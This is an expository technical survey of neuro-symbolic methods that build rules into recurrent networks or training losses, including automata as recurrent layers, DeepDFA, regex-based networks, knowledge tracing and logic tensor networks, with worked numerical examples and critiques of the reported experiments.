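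The weight $H$ has to be large because otherwise the sigmoid moves the unit's value toward 0.5 at each step, and the network loses track of the state. If a state leads back to itself, with a weight of $H$ and an offset of $-H/2$, the unit's next value is $\sigma(H(h - 0.5))$. With $H = 8$, a unit that starts at 1 goes to 0.982, then 0.979, and stays there. With $H = 3$, it goes to 0.82, 0.72 and 0.66, and after ten steps it is at 0.52, too close to 0.5 to tell whether the automaton is in that state. In this simple case, the memory lasts only if $H$ is greater than 4. Larger automata need larger weights, because the inactive units never reach exactly 0 and their small values add up when many of them feed into one state.

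Dave, Giles and colleagues review this early work in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (2024). Omlin and Giles showed in 1996 that the units of a provably stable second-order network settle close to 0 or 1. Researchers could also insert rules into second-order networks and refine them through training. According to a more recent theorem, $n + 1$ units are enough to simulate any automaton with $n$ states.

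### An ordering rule as a recurrent layer

Mezini and colleagues use the rule that every *a* must eventually be followed by *b* as their running example. An automaton can track this rule with only two working states. It is in the "clear" state when every *a* so far has been followed by a *b*, and in the "waiting" state otherwise. It starts in the clear state. Reading *a* moves it to waiting, reading *b* moves it to clear, and any other activity, such as *c*, changes nothing. Because the rule can only be settled when the case ends, they add an end marker and two permanent states. The end marker moves the automaton from clear to "satisfied" and from waiting to "violated".

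Each symbol becomes a matrix with one row for the current state and one column for the next, in the order clear, waiting, satisfied, violated:

$$T[a] = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix} \quad T[b] = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix} \quad T[\text{end}] = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&0&1\\ 0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix for *c* has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so it leaves the state as it was. The hidden state is a row of four numbers with a 1 for the current state, and each step multiplies it by the matrix for the symbol just read:

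| Symbol read | Hidden state | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | clear |
| c | (1, 0, 0, 0) | clear |
| a | (0, 1, 0, 0) | waiting |
| c | (0, 1, 0, 0) | waiting |
| b | (1, 0, 0, 0) | clear |
| end | (0, 0, 1, 0) | satisfied |

If the case had ended after the second *c*, the last state would have been (0, 0, 0, 1), a violation.

The whole computation is $h_t = h_{t-1}\,T[x_t]$. This is a linear recurrent layer because, for a given symbol, each entry of $h_t$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $h_{t-1}$. It is the second-order update with the sigmoid and offset removed and weights of 1 in place of $H$. Without the sigmoid, the 0s and 1s stay exact for sequences of any length.

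One automaton can encode several rules, but it may grow quickly. Ten rules of this kind, each about a different pair of activities, would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 working states, one for each combination of pending rules. A designer can avoid this by running ten small automata side by side.

### DeepDFA

Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026), in *DeepDFA*, use the same layer when the symbols are uncertain, for instance because another network has to recognise them in images. The input is then a probability $p_t[j]$ for each symbol $j$, and the layer averages over the symbols:

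$$h_t = \sum_j p_t[j]\,\big(h_{t-1}\,T[j]\big)$$

Suppose the automaton is in the waiting state and the next event is *b* with probability 0.7, *a* with probability 0.2 and *c* with probability 0.1. The new hidden state is (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0), which means a 70% chance that the automaton is clear and a 30% chance that it is still waiting. The entries always sum to 1. They are true probabilities if the uncertainty about one event is independent of the uncertainty about the others, so they are easier to interpret than the truth values of fuzzy logic. They can also be used in training, because a small change in an input probability produces a proportional change in the state. This is why Mezini and colleagues use the layer in a training loss.

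A designer inserts a known automaton by copying its 0s and 1s into the layer's parameters. DeepDFA passes these through a softmax, with a temperature that controls how close the results stay to 0 and 1. The softmax preserves the inserted automaton's predictions only at a low temperature, although Umili and colleagues say that it does not affect them. With four states and a temperature of 1, the softmax turns a 1 into e/(e + 3) ≈ 0.48, and the layer soon stops tracking the automaton's state. At a temperature of 0.1, the value is 0.9999.

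In experiments, DeepDFA did better than LSTMs, Transformers and two earlier systems that combine automata with neural networks. The ordinary networks had to learn the rule governing the sequences from examples, while DeepDFA was given it in advance, so a large advantage was to be expected. The results show that the layer can use a correct rule, but not that it can cope with a rule that may be wrong.

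Umili and Capobianco (2024), in an earlier paper also titled *DeepDFA*, learned the automaton from labelled sequences instead. Training starts at a temperature of 1, where every transition is a blend of possibilities. The temperature is lowered slightly after each pass through the data, which pushes each row of the matrices towards a single 1. A standard algorithm then merges states that behave identically. In the best five of ten runs on random automata with 30 states and three symbols, the learned automata classified all test sequences correctly and had 28 states on average. With 1% of the training labels wrong, accuracy averaged 98.7% over all ten runs, but the automata grew to 55 states.

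The resulting automaton is readable in a narrower sense than an inserted rule. Anyone can follow the 84 transitions of an automaton with 28 states and three symbols, but the states have numbers instead of names. Someone has to work out what state 17 stands for, and it may not correspond to anything a teacher or caseworker has a word for. The test sequences also came from real automata, so a small, exact automaton existed for them, but one may not exist for pupils' answers.

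### Regular expressions with word embeddings

In *Cold-Start and Interpretability*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) started with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. Companies already use them as rules for classifying text. One of the paper's rules labels any sentence containing "how far", "how long" or "distance" as a question about distance, such as "tell me how far is oakland airport from downtown". Every regular expression has an equivalent automaton, which gives a linear recurrent layer as before, with one matrix per word.

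That is a great many numbers. With 10,000 words and 100 states, the matrices would have 100 million entries. Jiang and colleagues therefore approximate them with three much smaller tables, which changes the update to

$$h_t = \big((h_{t-1} D_1) * v_t\big)\, D_2^{\top}$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are matrices shared by all words, $*$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and $v_t$ is a vector for the current word. This vector is an embedding, but it comes from the rules, so two words that play the same part in every rule have the same one. For an automaton with 100 states, vectors of 100 numbers kept the approximation error to about 1% or less.

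They then mix in ordinary word embeddings, which an earlier model learned from large amounts of text:

$$z_t = \beta v_t + (1-\beta)\,u_t G$$

The mixture $z_t$ replaces $v_t$ in the update, $u_t$ is the ordinary embedding, and $\beta$ sets the balance in the mixture. The matrix $G$ starts with values that make $u_t G$ as close as possible to $v_t$, so at first the network still behaves much like the rules. During training, a word that no rule mentions can come to act like a similar word that a rule does mention. A last layer uses the Łukasiewicz versions of "and" and "or" to combine the matches into a score for each label.

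Jiang and colleagues tested the network on airline enquiries with 26 labels, general questions with six, and text messages labelled as spam or not spam. The table compares it with a gated recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions. One version of the gated network also received the results of the regular expressions as extra inputs.

| Accuracy (%) | Airline enquiries | Questions | Spam |
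|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions alone | 87.0 | 64.4 | 93.2 |
| Rule-based network, no training | 86.5 | 62.0 | 93.0 |
| Gated network, 1% of the data | 70.7 | 62.7 | 89.6 |
| Gated network with rule inputs, 1% | 82.8 | 66.3 | 91.0 |
| Rule-based network, 1% | 90.4 | 67.8 | 93.1 |
| Gated network, all the data | 96.8 | 91.5 | 98.4 |
| Rule-based network, all the data | 96.5 | 91.3 | 98.8 |

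Before training, the network is nearly as accurate as the rules, and most of the small loss in accuracy comes from the approximation and the word embeddings. The benefit of the rules is clearest with 1% of the data, which is 40 to 50 labelled sentences. With that much data, the rule-based network is almost 20 points ahead of the gated network on the airline enquiries, and about 8 points ahead of the version with rule inputs. With all the data, the differences are under half a point.

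Jiang and colleagues also trained gated networks without human labels, using the regular expressions to label the training sentences. These networks were about as accurate as the rules on all three tasks. They needed thousands of unlabelled sentences, whereas the rule-based network needed none, but a company with plenty of old enquiries could use either method.

The linear layer depends on its rules more than its final scores show. When it started from random weights and trained on all the data, it reached 92.2% on the airline enquiries, 80.6% on the questions and 95.4% on spam. The gated network, also without rules, did better on every task, by 11 points on the questions. Much of the accuracy the rules add with full data therefore makes up for the linear layer's weaker design, which was chosen because it is easier to interpret.

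*Neuralizing Regular Expressions for Slot Filling* (Jiang, Jin and Tu, 2021) extended the method to labelling individual words in a sentence, again with the largest gains when training data were scarce. *Generalize Symbolic Knowledge with Neural Rule Engine* (Li, Xu and Lu, 2018) had kept closer to the wording of the regular expressions. Each operation, such as finding a word or checking that one phrase follows another, is a separate module, and some modules are small neural networks. A person can see which step of the rule succeeded, but not why a neural module matched a phrase.

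### Bayesian knowledge tracing as a recurrent cell

Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) is a state machine with two states for each skill. In *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery*, Khajah (2024) turned it into a recurrent cell that trains by gradient descent. The cell has five parameters per skill: the initial probability of mastery, the guess and slip rates, and the probabilities of learning and forgetting the skill between questions.

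The calculation again multiplies a row of numbers by a matrix, with one matrix for a right answer and another for a wrong one. Suppose that the guess rate is 0.2, the slip rate 0.1, the chance of learning 0.15 and the chance of forgetting 0. In the order not mastered, mastered, the matrices are

$$M_{\text{right}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.17 & 0.03\\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \qquad M_{\text{wrong}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.68 & 0.12\\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

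The 0.03, for example, is the chance that a pupil without mastery guesses correctly and then learns the skill, 0.2 × 0.15. Dividing the second entry of the hidden state by the sum of both gives the probability of mastery. For a pupil who starts at 0.4, the cell computes the following:

| Answer | Probability of mastery afterwards | Predicted chance of a right answer next |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.40 | 0.48 |
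| Right | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Right | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Wrong | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The mistake lowers the prediction only moderately, because a pupil who has mastered the skill still slips one time in ten.

Basic Bayesian knowledge tracing treats every skill separately and every question on a skill as equally hard. Khajah's extensions let the guess and slip rates vary with the question and with the pupil's general ability. A new pupil's ability is unknown, so the model runs several copies of the cell, each with a different assumed ability, and gives more weight to the copies that have predicted the pupil's answers well. On seven of eight data sets, the extended models came within 0.04 AUC of the best models available. But their parameters are harder to interpret, because a guess rate that rises with ability measures more than luck. Another extension learns which questions belong to which skill, but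 someone has to look at the questions to name the skills it finds.

### Whether the states keep their meaning

Training cannot change a frozen automaton's transitions, but it may still change what the automaton's input symbols mean. In one of the tasks that Umili and colleagues describe, a robot has to visit a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before it reaches a door. The system is given this rule but has to learn what the objects look like from the rewards alone. If visiting either object first earns the same reward, a network that labels every pickaxe a gem and every gem a pickaxe fits the rewards perfectly. The state for "has the pickaxe, needs the gem" then means that the robot has the gem and needs the pickaxe. This problem is largely absent with event logs and pupils' records, where the symbols are already labelled.

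They have a different problem, which is that most rules allow more than one prediction. In the clear state of the earlier example, the process may continue with *a*, *b* or *c*, and the rule does not rank them. A useful predictor needs more information, and if an LSTM beside the automaton supplies it, the model again has a hidden state that nobody can read. Bayesian knowledge tracing avoids this because its two states and its guess and slip rates are enough to produce a prediction.

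Even so, the cell's structure does not fix what its two states mean. With a guess rate of 0.9, a slip rate of 0.8, no learning, a 0.15 chance of forgetting and a starting probability of 0.6, the cell makes exactly the same predictions as in the table above, but the labels are swapped, so pupils in the "mastered" state are right only 20% of the time. Because the predictions are identical, gradient descent can settle on either version. A designer can rule out the reversed one by requiring the guess and slip rates to stay below one half, and should check the fitted values before showing them to a teacher.

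KBANN's extra units can let a network bypass the inserted rules. Hooshyar, Azevedo and Yang studied a game in which players steer a mouse through a maze to collect cheese. The inserted rules tied a high score to skills such as debugging and to concepts such as loops, partly to stop the network from relying on the amount of cheese, since a player can collect plenty with a random strategy. After training, the unit for concepts still gave its largest weights to loops and conditionals, and the unit for skills to debugging and simulation, as intended. In the extracted rule for the final score, however, they report a weight of 0.83 for concepts, 2.00 for skills and 2.42 for each of two unnamed spare units. Both spare units have positive weights only for cheese, so the network still relied on cheese to predict the score.

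Jiang and colleagues' network can drift in both ways, because training may change its transitions freely and it may include up to 30 spare states. Before training, each entry of its hidden state is the number of ways the automaton could have reached the corresponding state. After training, the weights can be fractions or negative numbers, so the entries no longer have a definite meaning. To recover readable rules, Jiang and colleagues rebuilt the matrices, set every weight above a threshold to 1 and the rest to 0, and rounded the last layer similarly.

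| Accuracy (%) | Airline enquiries | Questions | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original regular expressions | 87.0 | 64.4 | 93.2 |
| Network trained on all the data | 96.5 | 91.3 | 98.8 |
| Rules recovered after training | 87.5 | 73.6 | 92.0 |

The recovered rules are better than the originals on two tasks, so inserting, training and extracting can improve a set of rules. But they score lower than the fully trained network, by 9 points on the airline enquiries, 18 on the questions and 7 on spam. Most of what the network learned was in the exact sizes of the weights, which rounding removes. The gap also limits how well the rules can explain the network. An 18-point difference in accuracy means the rules and the network give different answers to at least 18% of the questions, and for those the rules describe a decision the network did not make.

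The recovered rules are also not always easy to read. For the label "aircraft", the network learned to react to relevant words, "jet" and "737", but another transition in the same rule accepts any of 787 different words.

### Reading an automaton out of an ordinary network

There would be less need to insert rules if people could reliably extract an automaton from an ordinary recurrent network after training it. Dave and colleagues tested how reliable extraction is on 3,600 networks of four types, each with ten random starting points. The networks learned artificial languages, in which a sequence is correct if it follows a known rule. Seven were the Tomita languages, a standard set with simple rules such as "the numbers of *a*s and *b*s are both even". The other four consisted of correctly nested brackets.

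They compared two methods of extracting an automaton from the network. The first records the hidden state at every step, groups similar ones into clusters and treats each cluster as a state of the automaton. Its transitions are based on which cluster tends to follow which. The second, called L\*, runs the network on chosen sequences and builds an automaton that matches its classifications. It checks the automaton against a rough division of the network's hidden states into regions, which it refines where necessary. Whenever it finds a sequence that the network and the automaton classify differently, it extends the automaton.

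On the Tomita languages, L\* and clustering produced automata of similar accuracy when the networks were fully trained. The rule about even numbers needs four states, but L\* sometimes returned more than 200, while clustering usually stayed below ten. Umili and Capobianco also got oversized automata from L\*. On their random automata with 30 states and three symbols, the extracted automata averaged 373 states and classified only 62% of the test sequences correctly.

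The methods differed more when Dave and colleagues stopped training early, at about 85% accuracy, which is closer to what networks achieve on real data. L\* then failed to produce valid automata from LSTMs and gated networks on two of the Tomita languages. On the bracket languages, the accuracy of its automata had a standard deviation of 16 to 22 percentage points across random starts for two of the network types, compared with 5 to 15 for clustering. Some of L\*'s automata did worse than guessing. No finite automaton can recognise brackets nested to unlimited depth, so even a perfect method could only have approximated these languages.

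The type of network mattered as much as the method. Automata from second-order networks, the kind Giles and Omlin had used, varied by only 0.5 to 3 points on the bracket languages with either method. Gated networks classified the brackets more accurately, but the automata extracted from them were worse. Giles, a pioneer of second-order networks, is an author of the study, but the result also fits the mathematics, since these networks have a separate set of recurrent weights for each symbol, just as an automaton has a separate set of transitions.

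Dave and colleagues favour clustering partly because its automata are small and close to the true rule. That standard suits someone who wants to discover the rule behind the data, but not someone who wants to explain the network. A network that is right 85% of the time does not follow the true rule, so an automaton that does would hide the network's mistakes. Some of L\*'s surplus states may come from fitting those mistakes. Dave and colleagues scored the automata on the correct labels and not on their agreement with the network, so their results cannot show whether an inaccurate automaton is a faithful account of a flawed network or a poor extraction.

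## Rules used only as a training signal

Building rules into a network limits which kinds of network can be used. Jiang and colleagues had to use a linear layer that predicted worse than an ordinary gated network when neither had rules, and Responsible-DKT depends on a library that can build a separate network for every pupil. Mezini and colleagues keep the network's architecture unchanged and put the rules in the training loss, which rises when the network assigns probability to sequences that break a rule. The rules affect only the weights, so the trained model is an ordinary LSTM or Transformer that runs without the rules.

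This works with any network that outputs a probability for each possible next item, so an organisation can keep its existing model, and predictions take no longer than before. The main aim is for the predicted sequences to obey the rules, and readability is secondary. For example, an office can't plan the remaining steps of a travel claim from a prediction in which it pays the claim before anyone approves it. Mezini and colleagues add that people often know such rules before they have collected any data, and that a rule may stay valid when the process changes and old records become misleading.

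Their objective combines two losses:

$$L = \alpha L_{D} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\phi}$$

Here $L_D$ is the usual loss for predicting the next event in recorded cases, and $L_\phi$ is the loss for breaking the rules. The designer sets $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. When $\alpha$ is 1, the network learns from the data alone. The rule loss has a local version and a global version, and both use an automaton to track the rules.

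### A penalty at each step

The local loss penalises predictions that would break a rule irreversibly. The example is again the rule that every *a* must eventually be followed by *b*, which a case can break for good only by ending in the "waiting" state. The training case is *c, a, c, b, end*. Before each step, the network receives the true events so far and predicts the next one:

| Events so far | State | P(*a*) | P(*b*) | P(*c*) | P(end) | Forbidden probability |
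|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | clear | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| c | clear | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| c, a | waiting | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| c, a, c | waiting | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| c, a, c, b | clear | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0 |

At each step, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that remains allowed, and the local loss is the average over the five steps:

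$$L_\phi^{\text{loc}} = \frac{0 + 0 - \ln(0.85) - \ln(0.80) + 0}{5} \approx 0.077$$

Training can lower this number only by reducing the probability the network gives to ending the case too early. At the fourth step, the network gives *c* a much higher probability than *b*, and the rule loss doesn't correct this because *b* can still come later. A network that never predicted an ending would have a local loss of zero, but the data loss prevents this because real cases end.

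The local loss gives earlier feedback on prohibitions. If the rule is that *a* must never occur, then at every step the loss counts any probability on *a* as forbidden.

Noisy records are harder to handle. If a training case breaks a prohibition halfway through, every possible next activity from then on counts as a violation. The forbidden probability is then 1, and the formula takes the logarithm of 0. No change to the weights can reduce that term, so the program has to cap or skip it, and the network learns nothing about the rules from the rest of the case.

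### Scoring complete sequences

The local loss is computed on recorded cases, so it doesn't cover situations where the network must continue from its own predictions, as it does when predicting the rest of a case. For the global loss, the network completes a case several times during training. The automaton layer from DeepDFA then computes the probability that each completed sequence satisfies the rules, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the average probability.

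Choosing one activity from a list of probabilities is a discontinuous step, so gradients can't pass through it. Mezini and colleagues avoid this with the Gumbel-Softmax trick, which adds random noise to the logarithms of the probabilities and then applies a softmax at a low temperature. The output is almost a definite choice, such as 0.98 for *c* and 0.02 for *b*, but it still varies smoothly with the network's prediction.

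In their example, the network generates three sequences of four steps each:

| Most probable sequence | What happens | Probability of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, b, b | Satisfies the rule but has not ended | 0.17 |
| a, c, b, end | Satisfies the rule and ends | 0.80 |
| a, a, end, b | Ends while still waiting for *b* | 0.02 |

The average is 0.33, which gives a loss of −ln(0.33) ≈ 1.11. The network can lower the loss by giving more probability to endings that come after a *b*, or less to *a* itself.

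The global loss applies to any rule in temporal logic, but training is slower because the network has to generate whole sequences. It is also harder to optimise, since an early mistake in a sequence affects everything after it.

If the rules contradict one another, no sequence can satisfy them all, so both losses stay constant and the network learns from the data alone. A designer who does not check for contradictions might believe that the rules shaped the model.

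### Compliance on three event logs

Mezini and colleagues tested both losses on three real logs: travel permits (56 rules), closed problem reports (7 rules) and hospital treatment for sepsis (39 rules). They combined each log's rules into one automaton. The automata stayed small, with 6 to 13 states. To simulate bad records, they replaced between 10% and 40% of the activity labels in the training data with random ones. At 40%, only 4% of the sepsis training cases still obeyed all the rules.

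The table gives the results for LSTMs that always chose the most probable next activity. Compliance is the share of completed sequences that satisfy every rule. Similarity is based on the number of insertions, deletions, replacements and swaps needed to turn the predicted sequence into the true one. The value of $\alpha$ was 0.75 for the global loss and 0.25 for the local one.

| Log and noise | Compliance (%): data only | Global loss | Local loss | Similarity (%): data only | Global loss | Local loss |
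|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, 10% | 85.0 | 100 | 100 | 73.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 |
| Sepsis, 40% | 58.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 68.1 | 72.6 | 72.8 |
| Problem reports, 10% | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| Problem reports, 40% | 90.5 | 100 | 99.1 | 91.1 | 81.9 | 93.2 |

On the travel permits data at 40% noise, the global loss raised compliance from 79.6% to 100% and similarity from 85.9% to 86.9%. Results for transformers were similar.

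Compliance improved almost everywhere, but similarity did not always improve. On the noisiest problem reports, the global loss lowered similarity by nine points. On the sepsis log with 10% noise, setting $\alpha$ to 0.05, so that the rules dominated, gave perfect compliance with all 39 rules but cut similarity from 73.9% to 52.2%. The local loss was much less sensitive to $\alpha$. Even with $\alpha$ at 0.95, compliance on the noisiest sepsis data was 98.8% and similarity was 72.7%, so a small penalty was enough.

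Training also took fewer passes through the data. On the sepsis log with 10% noise, the plain LSTM needed 1,327 passes on average, compared with 568 with the global loss and 880 with the local one. Training may not have taken less computing time, though, because each pass takes longer when the network has to generate complete sequences.

The set-up favoured the rules, however. Mezini and colleagues mined them from the test set, keeping those that held in at least 85% of its cases. They then removed every case that broke any of the rules from both the training and the test data. The rules were therefore true of every test case, and they contained information about the test set that the plain LSTM never received. The noise affected only the training cases. The experiment shows that the losses can teach a network correct rules when its training records are corrupt, but it cannot show how the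 network handles a rule that has exceptions.

Real exceptions are also unlikely to resemble random relabelling. If staff skip an approval whenever a claim is urgent, the violation is part of how the process works. A network trained to follow the rule would still predict the approval, so managers would get no warning about the claims that will go through without one. Training for compliance makes sense when a model recommends the next step, but it can cause errors when the model forecasts what people will do.

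### Why STLnet did not transfer

*STLnet*, an earlier method from 2020, corrects the network's predictions instead of penalising them. Ma, Gao and colleagues applied it to quantities such as traffic volume and air pollution. Whenever a predicted sequence broke a rule, their program searched for the nearest sequence that obeyed it, and the network learned from both the true sequence and the corrected one.

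In one four-step example, a value must always be at least 1 and must be 5 or less in at least one of the last three steps. The network predicts (0, 6.1, 7.2, 0.5). The nearest sequence that satisfies both conditions is (1, 6.1, 7.2, 1). The loss is a weighted sum of the prediction's distance from the true values and its distance from this corrected sequence.

Mezini and colleagues tried to use STLnet on event logs by translating their rules into its logic, but the program ran out of memory. They suspect the cause is the length of time the rules cover. STLnet's rules usually cover short intervals, such as the next two hours, whereas a rule such as "every *a* must eventually be followed by *b*" covers the entire case.

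Before training, Ma and colleagues' program expands each rule into a list of all the ways to satisfy it. In a case of ten events, the first position satisfies the rule if it has no *a*, or if a *b* occurs at any of the ten positions from there on, which makes 11 alternatives. The second position has ten alternatives, and so on down to two for the last. All ten positions must satisfy the rule at once, so there are 11 × 10 × … × 2, or nearly 40 million, combinations before any simplification. The automaton for the same rule has four states, however long the case is.

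STLnet also compares training with rules to enforcing them. On artificial data for six kinds of rule, the largest increase from training was from 0.8% to 75.6% of LSTM predictions obeying the rule. For a rule about unusual events, the share rose only from 59.5% to 61.9%, because few training examples involved such events. Correcting the finished predictions as well raised the share to 100% for every rule. A method that uses rules only during training cannot guarantee this, because it doesn't keep a corrector in use afterwards.

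### When adding rules ruined the predictions

Organisations also have rules about waiting times, ages and test results, which the order of activities does not capture. De Santis, Park and Zanichelli (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks*, added such rules to models that predict a yes-or-no outcome for each case. Simply including all the rules in training gave the LSTM an F1 score of 18.8 on the sepsis log, compared with 70.6 for a plain LSTM. F1 combines the share of a model's alarms that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and a perfect score is 100.

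The table shows F1 scores on four logs. The models were trained on earlier cases and tested on later ones. Each score is an average of five runs.

| Model (all with LSTMs) | Sepsis | Loans 2012 | Loans 2017 | Traffic fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM | 70.6 | 52.4 | 69.5 | 66.9 |
| Logic tensor network, labels only | 69.1 | 53.2 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| The same with all the rules | 18.8 | 45.0 | 66.3 | 46.4 |
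| The same after weighting and pruning | 75.8 | 57.3 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

The paper's text reports a score of 70.59 for the last model on the sepsis log, but according to its tables that is the plain LSTM's score. The last model therefore recovered 57 points, more than the text suggests. Its gain over a plain LSTM is smaller, at 5.2 points on sepsis, 4.8 on the 2012 loans and just over 1 on the other two logs.

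All except the plain LSTM are logic tensor networks, which Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) describe in detail in *Logic Tensor Networks*. The method expresses everything the network should learn as logical formulas with truth values between 0 and 1. "Grounding" here means mapping each symbol to numbers, which differs from its meaning in Responsible-DKT. In an example about surgery, Age(l) maps to the age of patient l, and P(l), "this patient will have complications", maps to the output of the LSTM.

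Even the labels become formulas. One is that P is true of every patient who had complications, and another is that P is false of every patient who did not. A rule from the hospital is one more formula in the list:

$$\forall l\,\big(\text{WaitTime}(l, \text{surgery}, \text{antibiotics}) > 2 \;\wedge\; \text{Age}(l) > 60 \;\rightarrow\; P(l)\big)$$

This means that every patient over 60 who waits more than two hours for antibiotics after surgery will have complications. The connectives use the product formulas of fuzzy logic. "For all" combines the truth values $u_1, \dots, u_n$ of the individual cases:

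$$\forall(u_1,\dots,u_n) = 1-\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(1-u_i)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is an ordinary average, and a higher $p$ gives more weight to the lowest values. For three patients with values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.70, but with $p = 2$ the result is 0.59. The same operation combines all the formulas into one score, and training minimises 1 minus that score.

The problem starts with the overall score. If there are 18 rules, the two label formulas make up only a tenth of the list, so the network can raise the score by satisfying the rules while fitting the labels less well. If most of the rules end in "the patient will have complications", for example, predicting complications for everybody satisfies all of those rules. The failed sepsis model was 21% accurate, far worse than tossing a coin. The simplest explanation is that it gave nearly every case the same answer,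 which was usually wrong.

Translating a rule into logic can also create conflicts with the labels. One example rule in the paper is that complications become less likely if antibiotics are given within two hours. Its formula covers only patients who had complications, and it replaces the lower risk with a requirement that P be false for those who received antibiotics in time, meaning that their complications did not happen. The label formula requires P to be true for these same patients.

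### Vacuous satisfaction

An if-then rule is true whenever its condition is false, so the rule about intercepts and graphs holds for every pupil who has not mastered intercepts. De Santis and colleagues attribute the collapse to this effect, called vacuous satisfaction, and argue that their networks found logical shortcuts instead of learning to predict.

The available shortcuts depend on which parts of a rule the network controls. Training cannot change a patient's age or the hours before the antibiotics, because both are fixed in the records, so the easiest way to satisfy a rule with those conditions is to change the conclusion, P. But when the condition is the output of a network, training can satisfy the rule by making the condition false, as with the upside-down nines that Takemura and Inoue describe.

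He, Dai and Li (2022) demonstrated this in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* with a small data set of blue circles, green squares, red triangles and grey stars. The network had labels for the shapes but not for the colours, and the only rule was "if it is blue, it is a circle", which was true of every example. The network initially recognised the colours correctly, but after training with the rule it no longer classified anything as blue.

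The examples that had nothing to do with the rule caused this. For example, if the network gives a green square a truth value of 0.1 for "blue" and 0.05 for "circle", the product version gives the rule a truth value of 1 − 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905, so the rule is nearly satisfied. But a small decrease in "blue" raises this value by 0.95 times the decrease, while a small increase in "circle" raises it by only 0.1 times the increase, so training mainly lowers "blue". Three quarters of the examples were neither blue nor circles, and their small effects added up. van Krieken and colleagues relate this imbalance to an old puzzle in philosophy. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a white shoe would seem to be evidence that all ravens are black.

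One remedy is to apply the rule only where its condition holds, which Badreddine and colleagues call a guarded quantifier. In their example, one of three cases does not meet the condition, and the conclusion has truth values of 0.7 and 0.8 in the other two. The rule scores (1 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.83 when all three cases count, but (0.7 + 0.8)/2 = 0.75 with the guard. If 98 cases failed the condition instead of one, the unguarded score would be 0.995. The guard also stops these irrelevant cases from contributing any gradient. It works only if the condition is definitely true or false, as with ages and waiting times but not with a network's guess about colour.

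He and colleagues therefore reduce or ignore the rule loss for examples where it is already small, since these are mostly the irrelevant ones. In a test where pictures replaced the digits in addition sums, with one labelled picture per class, this raised accuracy from 19% to 86%. The addition rules were unusually informative because three recognised digits often determine the fourth. In another test, the rules only linked classes to broader groups, such as sharks to fish. With one labelled picture per class, accuracy was 23.0% without rules, 22.9% with the ordinary rule loss and at best 23.6% with the corrected loss.

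### Weighting and pruning the rules

De Santis and colleagues use a two-stage method instead. In the first stage, which lasts five passes through the data, the label formulas have a weight of 0.8 and the rules a weight of 0.2, so the network learns mostly from outcomes. It then scores each rule on a separate validation set, and only rules above a threshold remain for the second stage of 50 passes. The score is

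$$g_i = \bar{s}_i \, e^{-\lambda \operatorname{Var}(s_i)}$$

where $\bar{s}_i$ is the rule's average truth value over the validation cases, $\operatorname{Var}(s_i)$ is its variance, and $\lambda$ is 1 or 2. The formula is meant to keep rules that are consistent and contribute to the prediction.

The table works through four invented rules with $\lambda = 2$:

| Rule | Truth values | Mean | Variance | Score |
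|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.8 in every case | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Erratic | 1 in 80% of cases, 0 in the rest | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Condition never holds | 1 in every case | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Condition holds in 2% of cases, and the conclusion is always false there | 1 in 98% of cases, 0 in the rest | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

The score separates a steady rule from an erratic one with the same average. But a rule whose condition never holds gets the highest score, and a rule that is wrong every time it applies scores better than the steady rule. If the program evaluates the formulas as the paper prints them, pruning does not remove vacuous rules and can even favour them. Keeping the rule that never applies has no effect on training, but it would mislead anyone reading the list of surviving rules about what the model had learned from. Keeping the rule that is always wrong would push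 predictions the wrong way in a few cases.

Scoring each rule only on cases that meet its condition would reveal the problem with the fourth rule. It would not resolve the third, because Badreddine and colleagues give "for all" a value of 1 when no case meets the condition. The designer would also need to know how many cases each score is based on.

Even so, the method worked on all four logs, and the problem it fixes is most likely rules that conflict with the labels. After five training passes dominated by the labels, the network's predictions roughly follow the data, and a rule that often contradicts those predictions gets a low score. De Santis and colleagues tested weighting and pruning only together, so how much each contributes is unknown.

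That explanation implies that pruning is most likely to remove rules that are mandatory even if the historical data suggest otherwise, such as a new regulation that old cases routinely violated. The need to enforce such rules is a main argument for adding rules to the network. A designer who has to enforce one would need to exempt it from pruning and then monitor its effect on accuracy.

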